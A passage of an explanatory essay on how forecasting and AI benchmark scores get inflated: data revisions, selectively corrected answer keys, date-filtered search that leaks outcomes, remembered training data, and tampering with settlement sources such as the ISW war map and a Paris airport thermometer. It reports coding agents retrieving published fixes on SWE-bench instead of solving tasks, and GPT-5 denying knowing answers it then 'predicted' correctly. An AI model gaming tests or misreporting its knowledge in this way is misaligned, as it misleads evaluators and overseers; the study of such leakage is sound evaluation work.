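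Earlier benchmark revisions contain some information about later ones. The Cleveland Fed ran a separate test for each February release from 2010 to 2025 and found a statistically significant relationship every year, although it has weakened recently. Each test combined many months of past revisions, and a significant result is weak evidence of how much the relationship would have reduced a forecaster's errors.

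Analysts can also apply nowcasting to a benchmark revision by trying to estimate the correction before it is published. The unemployment-insurance records behind the benchmark become public quarter by quarter, well before the bureau incorporates them into the payroll series. Axios' *The labor market's quiet upgrade* (2026) reported in June that the economist Guy Berger had used these records to estimate that the economy created about 230,000 more jobs through the end of 2025 than the payroll data showed. The records then covered roughly three-quarters of the period that the next benchmark will correct.

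The bureau's preliminary benchmark for March 2026 went slightly the other way. *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k* (Continuum Economics, 2026) reports that it lowered the job count by 79,000. That is about 0.05% of all payroll jobs, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the average size of a benchmark revision over the ten years before 2025 at 0.2%. Berger's estimate and the benchmark end in different months, so Berger could have been right about 2025. But anyone who extended the estimate to March and bet on an upward revision has so far been wrong about the direction. The final figure could still differ, as it did a year earlier, when a preliminary cut of 911,000 became 862,000.

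### When the choice of release reverses a ranking

Even a forecaster who ignores revisions can win or lose because of them. Suppose an agency first reports growth of 2.0% and later revises it to 3.0%. A model that forecast 2.1% is more accurate against the first release, but one that forecast 2.8% is more accurate against the revised figure.

| | Forecast | Error against first release (2.0) | Error against mature value (3.0) |
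|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A wins on the first release and B wins on the mature value. A is closer to any outcome below 2.45, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and B is closer to any outcome above it. The ranking therefore reverses whenever a revision moves the recorded value across 2.45.

If a and b are the two forecasts, the revision changes A's squared error minus B's by 2(b − a)(M − F). Here that is 2 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.4, which takes the gap from −0.63, in A's favour, to +0.77, in B's. The effect of a revision grows with the distance between the forecasts, so even a large revision barely changes the gap if the two models forecast nearly the same value.

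An operator who picks the release after seeing both values can choose the one that favours their system. Suppose two systems are equally good, so each has a 50% chance of leading on any one release. If the rankings on two releases were independent, at least one would favour the operator's system 75% of the time. With three releases, this rises to 87.5%. Real rankings usually agree from one release to the next, so the advantage is smaller, but the operator gets it without reporting any false numbers. An analyst can make the same choice innocently by scoring against whatever version is online that day.

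Leaving the release unspecified is also unfair to entrants who don't want to exploit it. If revisions average zero and nobody can predict them before the first release, the same point forecast is best for both the first release and the mature value, so entrants don't need to know which one counts. Otherwise they have to guess. In Faust and colleagues' data, British quarterly growth figures were revised up by an average of 0.3 percentage points between the first and final versions, so an entrant aiming at the mature value should have submitted a number 0.3 points higher than one aiming at the first release. Ahmed similarly argues that, for AI forecasting models, the two targets are separate questions and may favour different models.

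### First release or mature value

The first release arrives within weeks, so organisers can settle quickly and developers get feedback while it is still useful. It is also the number people react to. Most of the announcements in Kurov and colleagues' study moved financial markets within minutes, and a trader who wants to anticipate such a move needs to forecast the first release, even if the figure is later revised.

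A long wait can also bring in revisions unrelated to the event. Mankiw and Shapiro give the example of an agency deciding to count homemakers' work as part of national output, which would change every past figure even though the past economy was the same. They avoided this problem by using series with consistent definitions, but a contest organiser who relies on the published record may not have such series.

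Waiting for revised payroll data often makes little difference. Decker finds in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that revisions tend to be small, though they have grown in recent years.

The case for scoring against the mature value is that it is usually closer to what happened. Growth figures in particular can change a lot. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites a survey by Croushore in which the average size of revisions to output growth is above one percentage point at an annual rate. Kuang mentions that a revision turned reported US growth for the first quarter of 2014 into a contraction. A system that had correctly forecast the contraction would have looked wrong until the revision.

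In the noise example, a forecaster who knew every mature value exactly would still have a mean squared error of 1.0 against the first release. The forecaster could improve this score only by predicting the agency's measurement errors.

Organisers who prefer the mature value have to decide how long to wait, and a few months may not be enough. Clements and Galvão cite a study of 18 developed countries in which the average revision to quarterly growth was 0.18 percentage points within five months and 0.40 within three years.

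The choice of release matters little for series with small revisions. Agyekum and Obese found that revisions to consumer price inflation are tiny, so an organiser can use the first release and settle at once. For payrolls and economic output, the mature value is the better target for testing whether a system understands the economy, provided the organiser fixes the waiting period before anyone submits a forecast. If the aim is to predict what markets will react to, the first release is the right target even when it is badly wrong.

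### How settlement rules treat revisions

Settling on the first release is practical for markets because traders want to be paid promptly. Under Kalshi's standard contract terms for economic statistics, revisions published after a contract expires do not count. Under such a rule, a contract on whether US employers added more than 100,000 jobs in June 2025 would pay out on the first figure of +147,000, despite the later revision to −13,000. Polymarket and the forecasting platform Metaculus write resolution criteria for each question, so the treatment of revisions can vary between questions.

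A rule that names the "first estimate" can still fail. The Bureau of Labor Statistics labeled its first published payroll figure for October 2025 a second estimate, so a strict reader could argue that the first estimate never existed. The rule is safer if it refers to the first value published for the month, whatever the publisher calls it.

Questions that add up several months of data need more care. For example, if the question is whether US payrolls grew between June and August 2025, the published figures give three different totals.

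| Method | June | July | August | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the three first releases | +147,000 | +73,000 | +22,000 | +242,000 |
| Use the September 5, 2025 release for all three | −13,000 | +79,000 | +22,000 | +88,000 |
| Use the February 11, 2026 release for all three | −20,000 | +64,000 | −70,000 | −26,000 |

A rule that specifies only "according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics" permits all of them. Holders of "no" contracts would have a reason to argue for a later settlement and holders of "yes" contracts for an earlier one, and both could cite official numbers.

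### Corrected answer keys

Many AI benchmarks score models against a fixed list of questions and answers rather than on forecasts. People correct this *answer key* too, and as with the rewritten databases of analysts' recommendations, the changes can favour some of those being measured.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Models A and B each answer 900 questions correctly, 855 of the 950 with a correct key and 45 of the other 50. On those 50, the faulty key marks each model's 45 correct answers as wrong and two of its five wrong answers as right, because those two happen to match the key. Both models therefore start with 857 points, or 85.7%.

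A's developer now goes through the questions that A missed, as an engineer naturally would when trying to improve a model, and finds 48 of the key's 50 errors. The other two are on questions where A agreed with the faulty key, so nobody checks them. If the developer corrects the 48 errors and rescores only A, A gains 45 points and seems far better than B.

| Scoring method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
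| Original key | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 48 errors corrected, only A rescored | 90.2% | 85.7% |
| 48 errors corrected, both rescored | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| All 50 errors corrected, both rescored | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Applying the corrected key to both models reduces A's lead from 4.5 percentage points to 0.4. The remaining lead comes from the two questions that the developer never checked, where the key still marks A's wrong answers as correct and B's correct answers as wrong. The example assumes that B answered both questions correctly and that its own lucky matches were on other questions. To remove the remaining lead, someone also has to check the questions that A was marked as getting right.

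Deleting questions is harder to put right. Suppose A's developer instead argues that 30 of the questions A missed are ambiguous and should not count. A's score rises to 857 out of 970, or 88.4%. If B had earned credit on half of the 30, it scores 842 out of 970, or 86.8%, on the same shorter list. A now leads by 1.5 points even though the organiser rescored everyone. Each deletion may be defensible by itself, but the result is biased because nobody looked for equally ambiguous questions among those that A got right.

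Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT used a better procedure to correct GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They ran several leading models on its 1,319 test questions and flagged any question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. They checked the 219 flagged questions by hand, kept 99, corrected the answers to 10 and removed 110 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They released the corrected version as GSM8K-Platinum in March 2025 and scored all the models on it.

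Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B each made 45 errors on the original test. On the corrected test, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. Most of the changes were deletions, which can favour one model, but the researchers did not choose which questions to examine based on a single developer's failures. It is more likely that the faulty questions had hidden a real difference between the models. A changed ranking after a correction is therefore not a sign of manipulation. Manipulation should be judged by how the checkers chose the questions and whether they rescored every model.

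OpenAI took a more selective sample in an audit it published in February 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real software problems, and OpenAI examined the 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws, such as tests that reject working solutions, in about 59% of them, which is roughly 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The audit could not measure how often the tests accept bad solutions, because those cases would mostly be among the tasks o3 had passed. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same, rather than using the result to raise its own score.

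## Finding later information through search, memory and files

A tester can keep corrected numbers out of a language model's inputs by giving it only as-of data, but later information can still reach the model through web search, its training text or files in its working environment. Sometimes the model can also infer the answers from the questions themselves, because the tester could only use questions that had already settled.

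### Old pages with new content

Many backtests let a model search the web but limit the results to pages dated before the forecast date. The search engine leaves out pages with later dates, but it searches today's web, so the remaining pages may have been edited since the forecast date.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of date-limited searches that returned later information. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

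Some pages carry the wrong date. A page on NATO was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining in 2023. An omission can also help answer a question. For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

To find out how common such leaks are, El Lahib and colleagues searched for pages about 393 settled Metaculus questions. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the team collected about 100 pages each from Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date limit set to the day the question opened. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated how much each page revealed. Its ratings matched human ratings on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

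| At least one page for the question contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| A weak hint or more | 94% | 96% |
| Strong evidence of the answer or more | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

About a third of all the pages contained some information from after the date limit. On Google, the share was 46% for questions opened in 2021 and 27% for those opened in 2025, possibly because older pages had more time to change.

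The team then measured how the leaks affected a score. They took 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned the answer, and had gpt-oss-120b forecast each one using different sets of pages. The model's training data ended before 2025, so it could not have remembered the outcomes.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
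| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong evidence or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

With clean pages the model did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. With leaking pages its score was about half as high.

This overstates the effect on a typical backtest, because the answer had leaked for every one of these questions and the model didn't have to pick out the leaking pages from dozens of others. As a rough guide, if 41% of the questions in a test gained this much and the rest gained nothing, the average score would fall from 0.242 to 0.187, which is still a larger difference than that between most competing models. The same language model did both the rating and the forecasting, so any misreading of a page could have affected both.

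A tester can try to remove every page that mentions later events. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter will miss some pages and can also inflate the model's score. A page that was updated to mention later events may have originally supported the wrong answer. A live forecaster would have read the original version and perhaps believed it, but the filter removes the page from the backtest.

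### Search rankings that reflect later importance

An unedited page can still leak later information through its position in search results. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article about the Electoral College, although few people connected that date with US politics until the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

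Today's search engines have learned from what people wrote and clicked on after the events being forecast. If a model has to forecast which of twenty small companies a rival will buy, the engine may rank old articles about the one that was bought above articles about the other nineteen. The model could then pick the right company without reading anything written after the forecast date.

Paleka and colleagues can't prove that this happened in their examples, because nobody can now run the 2018 version of Google. But the mechanism is plausible, and using archived pages does not prevent it if a present-day search engine selects which pages are given to the model.

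### Recording the search results in advance

ForecastGym, the benchmark Tao and colleagues used to compare language models with market prices, deals with both problems by saving search results while the questions are still open. Results returned on a given day were available that day, regardless of the date on the page, and their ranking is also from that day.

The first batch opened on September 14, 2026, with 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi that would close within two weeks. Tao and colleagues left out questions whose market price was below 10% or above 90%. Every two days, a language model wrote up to four queries per question to find the rule and source that would settle it, the latest news, how often such events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not happen. The team sent these queries to four commercial search services (Tavily, Exa, Serper and Parallel), with up to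 two follow-ups where a service's results had gaps.

This produced about 131,000 search results in 614 sets, one for each question and collection date. After the questions had settled, the models read the saved sets in order, without access to live search, and gave a forecast for each. Tao and colleagues also hid pages that showed the question's market price so that the models could not copy it.

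To see what an ordinary backtest would have done, they took 60 of the settled questions and reran two of the original queries, with and without each service's date filter. A language model that was given the outcomes checked the results for leaks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the filtered results.

| Source of results | Outcome all but revealed, no date filter | Outcome all but revealed, with date filter | Brier score with date filter |
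|---|---|---|---|
| Exa, searched afterwards | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper, searched afterwards | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, saved while questions were open | 10% | – | 0.224 |

The 10% in the last row is mostly not leakage. It includes false alarms and cases in which the deciding fact was already public, such as when a film's review score had passed the threshold. Parallel, which has no filter to exclude later pages, virtually revealed 90% of the outcomes.

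With Exa's filtered results, Gemini scored far better than the market prices had on the full set of questions (0.176). Serper's improvement over the saved results was too small to rule out chance.

The filters failed because most web pages have no reliable date. Only 37% of the documents Tao and colleagues collected had a publication date, and about 7% of those dates were later than the day of collection, often because sports previews were given the date of the match. Exa's filter removed every result with a late date but let through the 61% that had no date. If a tester rejects undated pages, the model loses most of what a live forecaster could have read.

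The saved results also show how much a score depends on the search service. With Gemini as the forecaster, switching services changed the score by up to 0.043, while the four models in the main comparison differed by 0.027 when they all used Tavily's results. If each entrant in a contest uses its own search tool, the rankings may therefore reflect the tools as much as the models.

Letting Gemini keep notes from one collection date to the next made its forecasts steadier but only slightly more accurate. It changed its probabilities by an average of 4.5 percentage points between dates when it kept notes, compared with 8.4 when it had no memory of earlier forecasts.

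ForecastGym is limited as a test. Nearly three-quarters of the first batch concerned sports and culture. Because the queries are fixed, the replay can't measure how well a model searches for itself, and researchers have to collect a new batch to test a new way of searching.

### Published figures in a model's memory

Turning off web search does not help if the outcome was in the model's training data. A language model trained on text up to 2024 has been trained on news reports, textbooks and commentary about the economy of 2008, and it can't reliably forecast from 2007 without using them.

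In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 remembered US economic statistics without web access. They asked it ten times for the value of each series in each quarter since the 1940s and averaged the answers. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 for inflation. It did much worse on quarterly economic growth (1.07 points) and industrial production (2.60 points), which fluctuate more.

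Crane and colleagues also asked separately for the first release and the fully revised value of each growth figure. The model's answers mixed the two. On average, its answer for the revised value was closest to

0.41 × first release + 0.59 × revised value,

and its answer for the first release was closest to

0.66 × first release + 0.34 × revised value.

Suppose an agency first reported growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%. The model would typically answer about 2.3% when asked for the first release and about 2.6% when asked for the revised value, though individual answers varied widely around these averages. The 2.3% answer includes about a third of a revision that nobody knew about at the time of the first release. A backtest that relies on the model's memory of recent growth therefore starts from numbers that no agency published.

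The model's recollection of one quarter may also be influenced by what happened in the next. Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore later periods, then tested whether its errors were related to how far the next quarter's figure differed from professional forecasts. In data from 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, a next-quarter figure one percentage point above the forecast was associated with a recalled figure 0.16 points too high for the quarter before. This result appeared only after they controlled for current and past growth and the professionals' forecast, and it was absent when they used all the data since 1960. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

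The model also misjudged release dates. Crane and colleagues asked it to imagine it was the end of a particular day in 2014 or early 2015 and to name the latest month for which each of 13 monthly statistics was available. For any single statistic, the model rarely named a month whose figure was still unpublished. But on 20% of days, most of its answers for at least one of the 13 named an unpublished month. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to reduce out-of-date answers, the model named unpublished months more often for consumer prices.

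### Instructions to forget

Researchers often tell a model to ignore what it learned about events after the forecast date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether this works. They gave a model the US interest rate, inflation and growth as of May 2005, told it to ignore everything after May 2002 and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same numbers presented as figures for early 2030. A model that followed the instruction would have no obvious reason to answer differently.

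They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 answers to each version, using the open-weight models Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models gave significantly different forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth under the real and false dates. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. When the November 2008 figures carried their real date, the models treated them as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than when the same figures were dated 2030.

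This shows that the models disobeyed the instruction, but much of what they used may not have been hindsight. Forecasters in November 2008 already knew about the financial crisis. In the answers they read, Eliseev and Seleznev found few direct references to events after the forecast date, though models can use what they remember without mentioning it. In one clear case, an inflation forecast dated August 15, 2008, Qwen3 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices at the end of that year.

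To check whether the models were simply sensitive to dates, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for different future dates, which no model could have had information about. They found some differences, but most were much smaller than those between real and false dates.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction more directly, with multiple-choice questions about past stock prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions. It excluded numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, so that guessing would get about 27% right. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76% right.

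In another version, the model also had to state whether it already knew the answer or was predicting it. GPT-5 claimed knowledge in 39% of cases. When it was also told to answer as of the end of the previous month, this fell to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. For example, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 but "predicted" it correctly as 55.51, which a backtest would count as an excellent forecast.

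Testers also cannot rely on a model's own reports to select questions whose answers it has not learned. Among questions GPT-5 marked as unknown, it still chose the right answer 75% of the time for those from before its knowledge cutoff, compared with 33% for those from later periods.

Testing only on events after the model's stated training cutoff is safer, but stated cutoffs are approximate. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about the November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When they told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. A tester can avoid most of this doubt by using only events after the model's release, if the developer has not since added recent facts to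 the system prompt.

### From memory to better forecasts

A model may remember an outcome without using it in a forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for whether it does. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, lookahead propensity (LAP), is the probability the model assigned to the two definite answers:

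LAP = P(up) + P(down).

In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. When asked about that day without being shown any news, Llama assigned a probability of 99.99% to the answer "up". LAP averaged 0.88 for company news from 2020. For 2024, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023, LAP was practically zero in all 7,806 cases.

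The researchers then had Llama rate 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares, and compared the ratings with the next day's returns, using

return = β₁ × rating + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (rating × LAP) + error.

A positive β₃ means the ratings predict returns better when the model is more confident that it remembers the outcome. Without LAP in the equation, a rating one step higher was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened this relationship by 0.067 percentage points, or about 32%. In a similar test on companies' capital spending, it strengthened the relationship by about 12%.

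Memory is a likely cause, but LAP is highest when a company is in the news, and headlines may affect share prices more on those days anyway. Gao and colleagues point out that β₃ was not significant in 2024. This only weakly supports memory as the cause, because LAP was almost exactly zero throughout that year and varied too little to estimate an effect well.

LAP also measures confidence rather than knowledge. Qian and colleagues found that the same Llama model's accuracy on their questions fell to chance after mid-2021, although its responses still indicated that it had the answers until early 2023. Some of the high LAP values for those years may therefore reflect unfounded confidence. However, Gao and colleagues found that the direction Llama recalled helped predict returns over the whole period, so some of its recall was genuine.

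In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models, given only the date, whether US growth had been above or below 2% in a particular quarter. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing gives 0.5. Some models that could not have seen most of the outcomes in training still scored up to 0.64, apparently by associating certain periods with stronger growth, so a score of 0.6 on such a test does not prove that a model remembers the outcomes.

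Six of the seven modern models scored significantly better than a comparison model that could not know the outcomes. But when the researchers used the models to read Federal Reserve documents and estimate current growth, they detected no benefit from memory. The differences were only a few percent of the typical error, and the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% to 13% or more. Memory may matter little for this task, or the sample may have been too small to show its effect.

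Live forecasts avoid this difficulty. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatMacro* that ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past US inflation were about as accurate as standard benchmarks, while its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. Remembered outcomes could explain the gap, but so could the model's knowledge of economic conditions at the time of each forecast. It has read a great deal about conditions at past dates, but may know only what is in the prompt about the present. A backtest can therefore be too optimistic even when the model never uses a fact from after the forecast date.

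### Bug fixes in public code

Coding benchmarks built from real bugs have a similar problem. The AI agent receives an old version of a program and has to repair a fault that the program's developers have since fixed. Their fix is the later information, and it is often available on the public web or in the project's version history.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit by the coding-tool company Cursor. Cursor used a separate AI agent to read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditing agent, which did not see whether an attempt had succeeded, judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved the known fix rather than worked it out. Across all attempts, the model found the fix on the web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%.

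Sometimes the test environment revealed that a fix existed. In one task from 2019, the agent tried to reproduce a fault but could not, because the environment came with a newer version of the program that no longer had it. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

Cursor then removed the project history, blocked nearly all internet access, and reran the tests. It did the same on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark.

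| Benchmark | Model | Solved with access | Solved without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Access to the fixes changed the ranking. With access, Composer 2.5 scored about three points higher than the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, but without it, Composer scored more than four points lower. Removing access also shrank Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 15 points to 6. OpenAI's models generally had smaller gaps, of one to four points.

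The 63% figure overstates the share of successes that Opus 4.8 owed to retrieval. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of its 87 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro, but its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed off access. If the restrictions affected only the tasks with retrieved fixes, the model could solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself.

The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation, so even the 14-point gap may not be due entirely to lost access to answers. The size of the gap also depended on the prompt, with more retrieval when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes a benchmark built from private code, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

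The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed later changes from the project histories in their test environments, but Cursor had been using older copies of those environments. Removing the changes doesn't prevent models from finding fixes on the public web. The audit can't establish why the models look for fixes, though training that rewards passing tests could teach them to do so.

### Questions that only one answer could have settled

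A backtest can reveal an outcome even to a model with no search, no relevant memories and no files. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. Suppose a backtest in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was "no". A model that works out that the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore answer "no" with certainty.

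Scoring a question long before its deadline can give away the answer. If a tester in 2024 already knows whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be "yes", because "no" could not be confirmed until 2036.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a widely used dataset collected by Halawi and colleagues had settled early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had settled by August 2024. If these questions are of average difficulty, a system that exploits them could improve its Brier score from 0.20 to about 0.192 on the first dataset and 0.18 on the second.

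Writing questions after the fact from news reports introduces a related bias, because the reports mostly cover things that happened, often in details that nobody would have thought to ask about. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are this specific, though they call the judgment subjective. Even simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

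To prevent logical leakage, a tester can keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. The Queen Elizabeth question would then be usable from the day she would have turned 100. This filter leaves fewer questions and doesn't correct for the bias in what newspapers report.

### When looking things up is a skill

Some people will object that it seems odd to call an AI system's score inflated because it searched for existing fixes or remembered past statistics, since good programmers and analysts do the same. Jain accepts part of this objection and notes that some benchmarks are meant to test how well an agent uses everything available to it, including the web.

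The objection holds for claims about tasks whose answer already exists. Opus 4.8's 87.1% is good evidence that it can repair faults in public software when a fix is available online, which many users would value. A model that scores 0.080 by searching after the event is good at finding out what happened, which would be useful for checking facts or settling forecasting questions. A model that recalls the unemployment rate to within 0.07 points can answer questions about economic history, though Claude Sonnet 3.5's mixed growth figures show that it could not reliably distinguish first releases from revised ones.

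Finding existing answers through search does not show that a system can solve new problems or predict events, because the fix for a fault discovered this morning has not been published and next month's inflation figure is not yet available. ForecastGym gives some evidence that search can still help with real forecasts. With search results saved while the questions were open, Gemini's score improved from 0.300 to 0.218 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 0.260 to 0.217, compared with no search results. These gains support a claim about forecasting because the models had only pages that a live forecaster could have found.

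Many real jobs fall somewhere in between. Suppose a company expects one in ten of its software faults to have a published fix, and expects Opus 4.8 to perform otherwise as it did on SWE-bench Pro. It should expect the model to repair about 74.4% of the faults (0.1 × 87.1% + 0.9 × 73.0%). The company can calculate this only if the tester reports both scores.

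## Changing the record while the score is being decided

Someone who can change the record doesn't need to predict it or look it up. A false value only has to last until settlement, which is usually irreversible. The publisher may correct the value the next morning, but by then the organiser has awarded the score or the market has paid out.

Suppose a contest settles at midnight on the number a web page shows. An entrant changes the page from 40 to 60 at 11:55 p.m., and the publisher restores the 40 at 8 a.m. The entrant keeps the win, although anyone who checks the page later finds the correct figure.

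A bettor can cheat by changing the record of an event or by changing the event itself. In a market on how much forest will burn this summer, for example, a bettor could falsify the fire service's figures or start a fire. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) reported in August, as Polymarket contested a ban in France, that the platform faces accusations in several countries of tempting people to start fires. Comparing the fire service's figures with satellite images would expose falsified figures but not arson, because the forest would really have burned.

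A bettor can also dispute the rule, for example by arguing about which release of a statistic counts. This changes neither the record nor the event, and it is legitimate if the rule is unclear. Pressure on a publisher is harder to classify. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes. They were trying to falsify the record if the story was accurate, but asking for a correction if it was wrong.

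### The Myrnohrad map

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the war in Ukraine. Polymarket often uses the map to settle bets on which places Russia has captured, although ISW objects and says it never consented.

In November 2025, Polymarket bettors had wagered $1.3 million on whether Russia would take the town of Myrnohrad by November 15. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, a bet on "yes" offered a profit of up to 33,000%. Just before the question settled, someone at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) edited its map of the war to show Russia in control of a key intersection, although there was no sign of such an advance on the ground. Polymarket paid the winners, and the edit was gone by the next morning.

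*Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (ISW, 2025), issued on November 17, called the change an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised, but did not mention betting. It dates the edit to the night of November 15–16, US Eastern time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance appeared shortly before 10:48 UTC on November 15, most of a day earlier.

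On November 18, ISW removed a researcher's name from its map credits and website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him, but ISW did not confirm this. None of these accounts establishes that whoever made the edit had placed a bet or was working with someone who had.

Struct, a website that tracks Polymarket trades, reproduces the rule for a smaller question about an intersection in Myrnohrad, with a deadline of November 21. Russia would be counted as capturing the intersection if ISW's map shaded any part of it red, and "any subsequent loss of control will not be considered". The clause is legitimate because a town can change hands several times and the question was only whether Russia would capture the intersection by the deadline. But it also means nobody has to check the map again after the first red shading.

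The same rule excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map". If the $1.3 million question had similar wording, the losers could reasonably have argued that an unauthorised edit was an error. But the exclusion only helps if someone recognises the error before the market pays out, and ISW's statement came too late. The rule for the smaller question also allowed a competing map, DeepStateMap, only if ISW's was unavailable, so it would not have counted even if it contradicted the edit.

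Some Polymarket users suspect that an earlier ISW map was also altered for a bet. On October 29, just before a question settled, the map showed Russian forces holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while two competing maps did not. This is weak evidence, because mapmakers working from incomplete reports often disagree about a front line.

ISW now puts a note on the map when its team starts making changes. While the note is up, the map "should not be regarded as representing our canonical assessment" for that day. When the team finishes, a second note marks the changes as final. A market could avoid paying out on a half-finished edit by settling only on a map marked final.

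The labels alone would probably not have prevented the Myrnohrad payout. The edit appeared overnight, before the next day's work began, when the map would normally still have shown the previous day's "final" note. To close this gap, ISW would need to save a dated copy when it finalises the map, and the market would need to settle on that copy instead of the live page.

### The Paris airport thermometer

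Polymarket also takes bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled them on readings from a single station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France.

On the evening of April 6, the reading there suddenly rose by 4°C. On April 15, the temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Insurance Journal reports that humidity also plunged, which would fit a heat source near the instrument. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the data firm Bubblemaps that found no other station in the area recorded the second spike.

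A daily maximum is particularly easy to corrupt because later readings can't lower it. A reading that is 5 degrees too high for 20 minutes can raise the day's maximum by several degrees, but it raises the 24-hour average by only 0.07 degrees.

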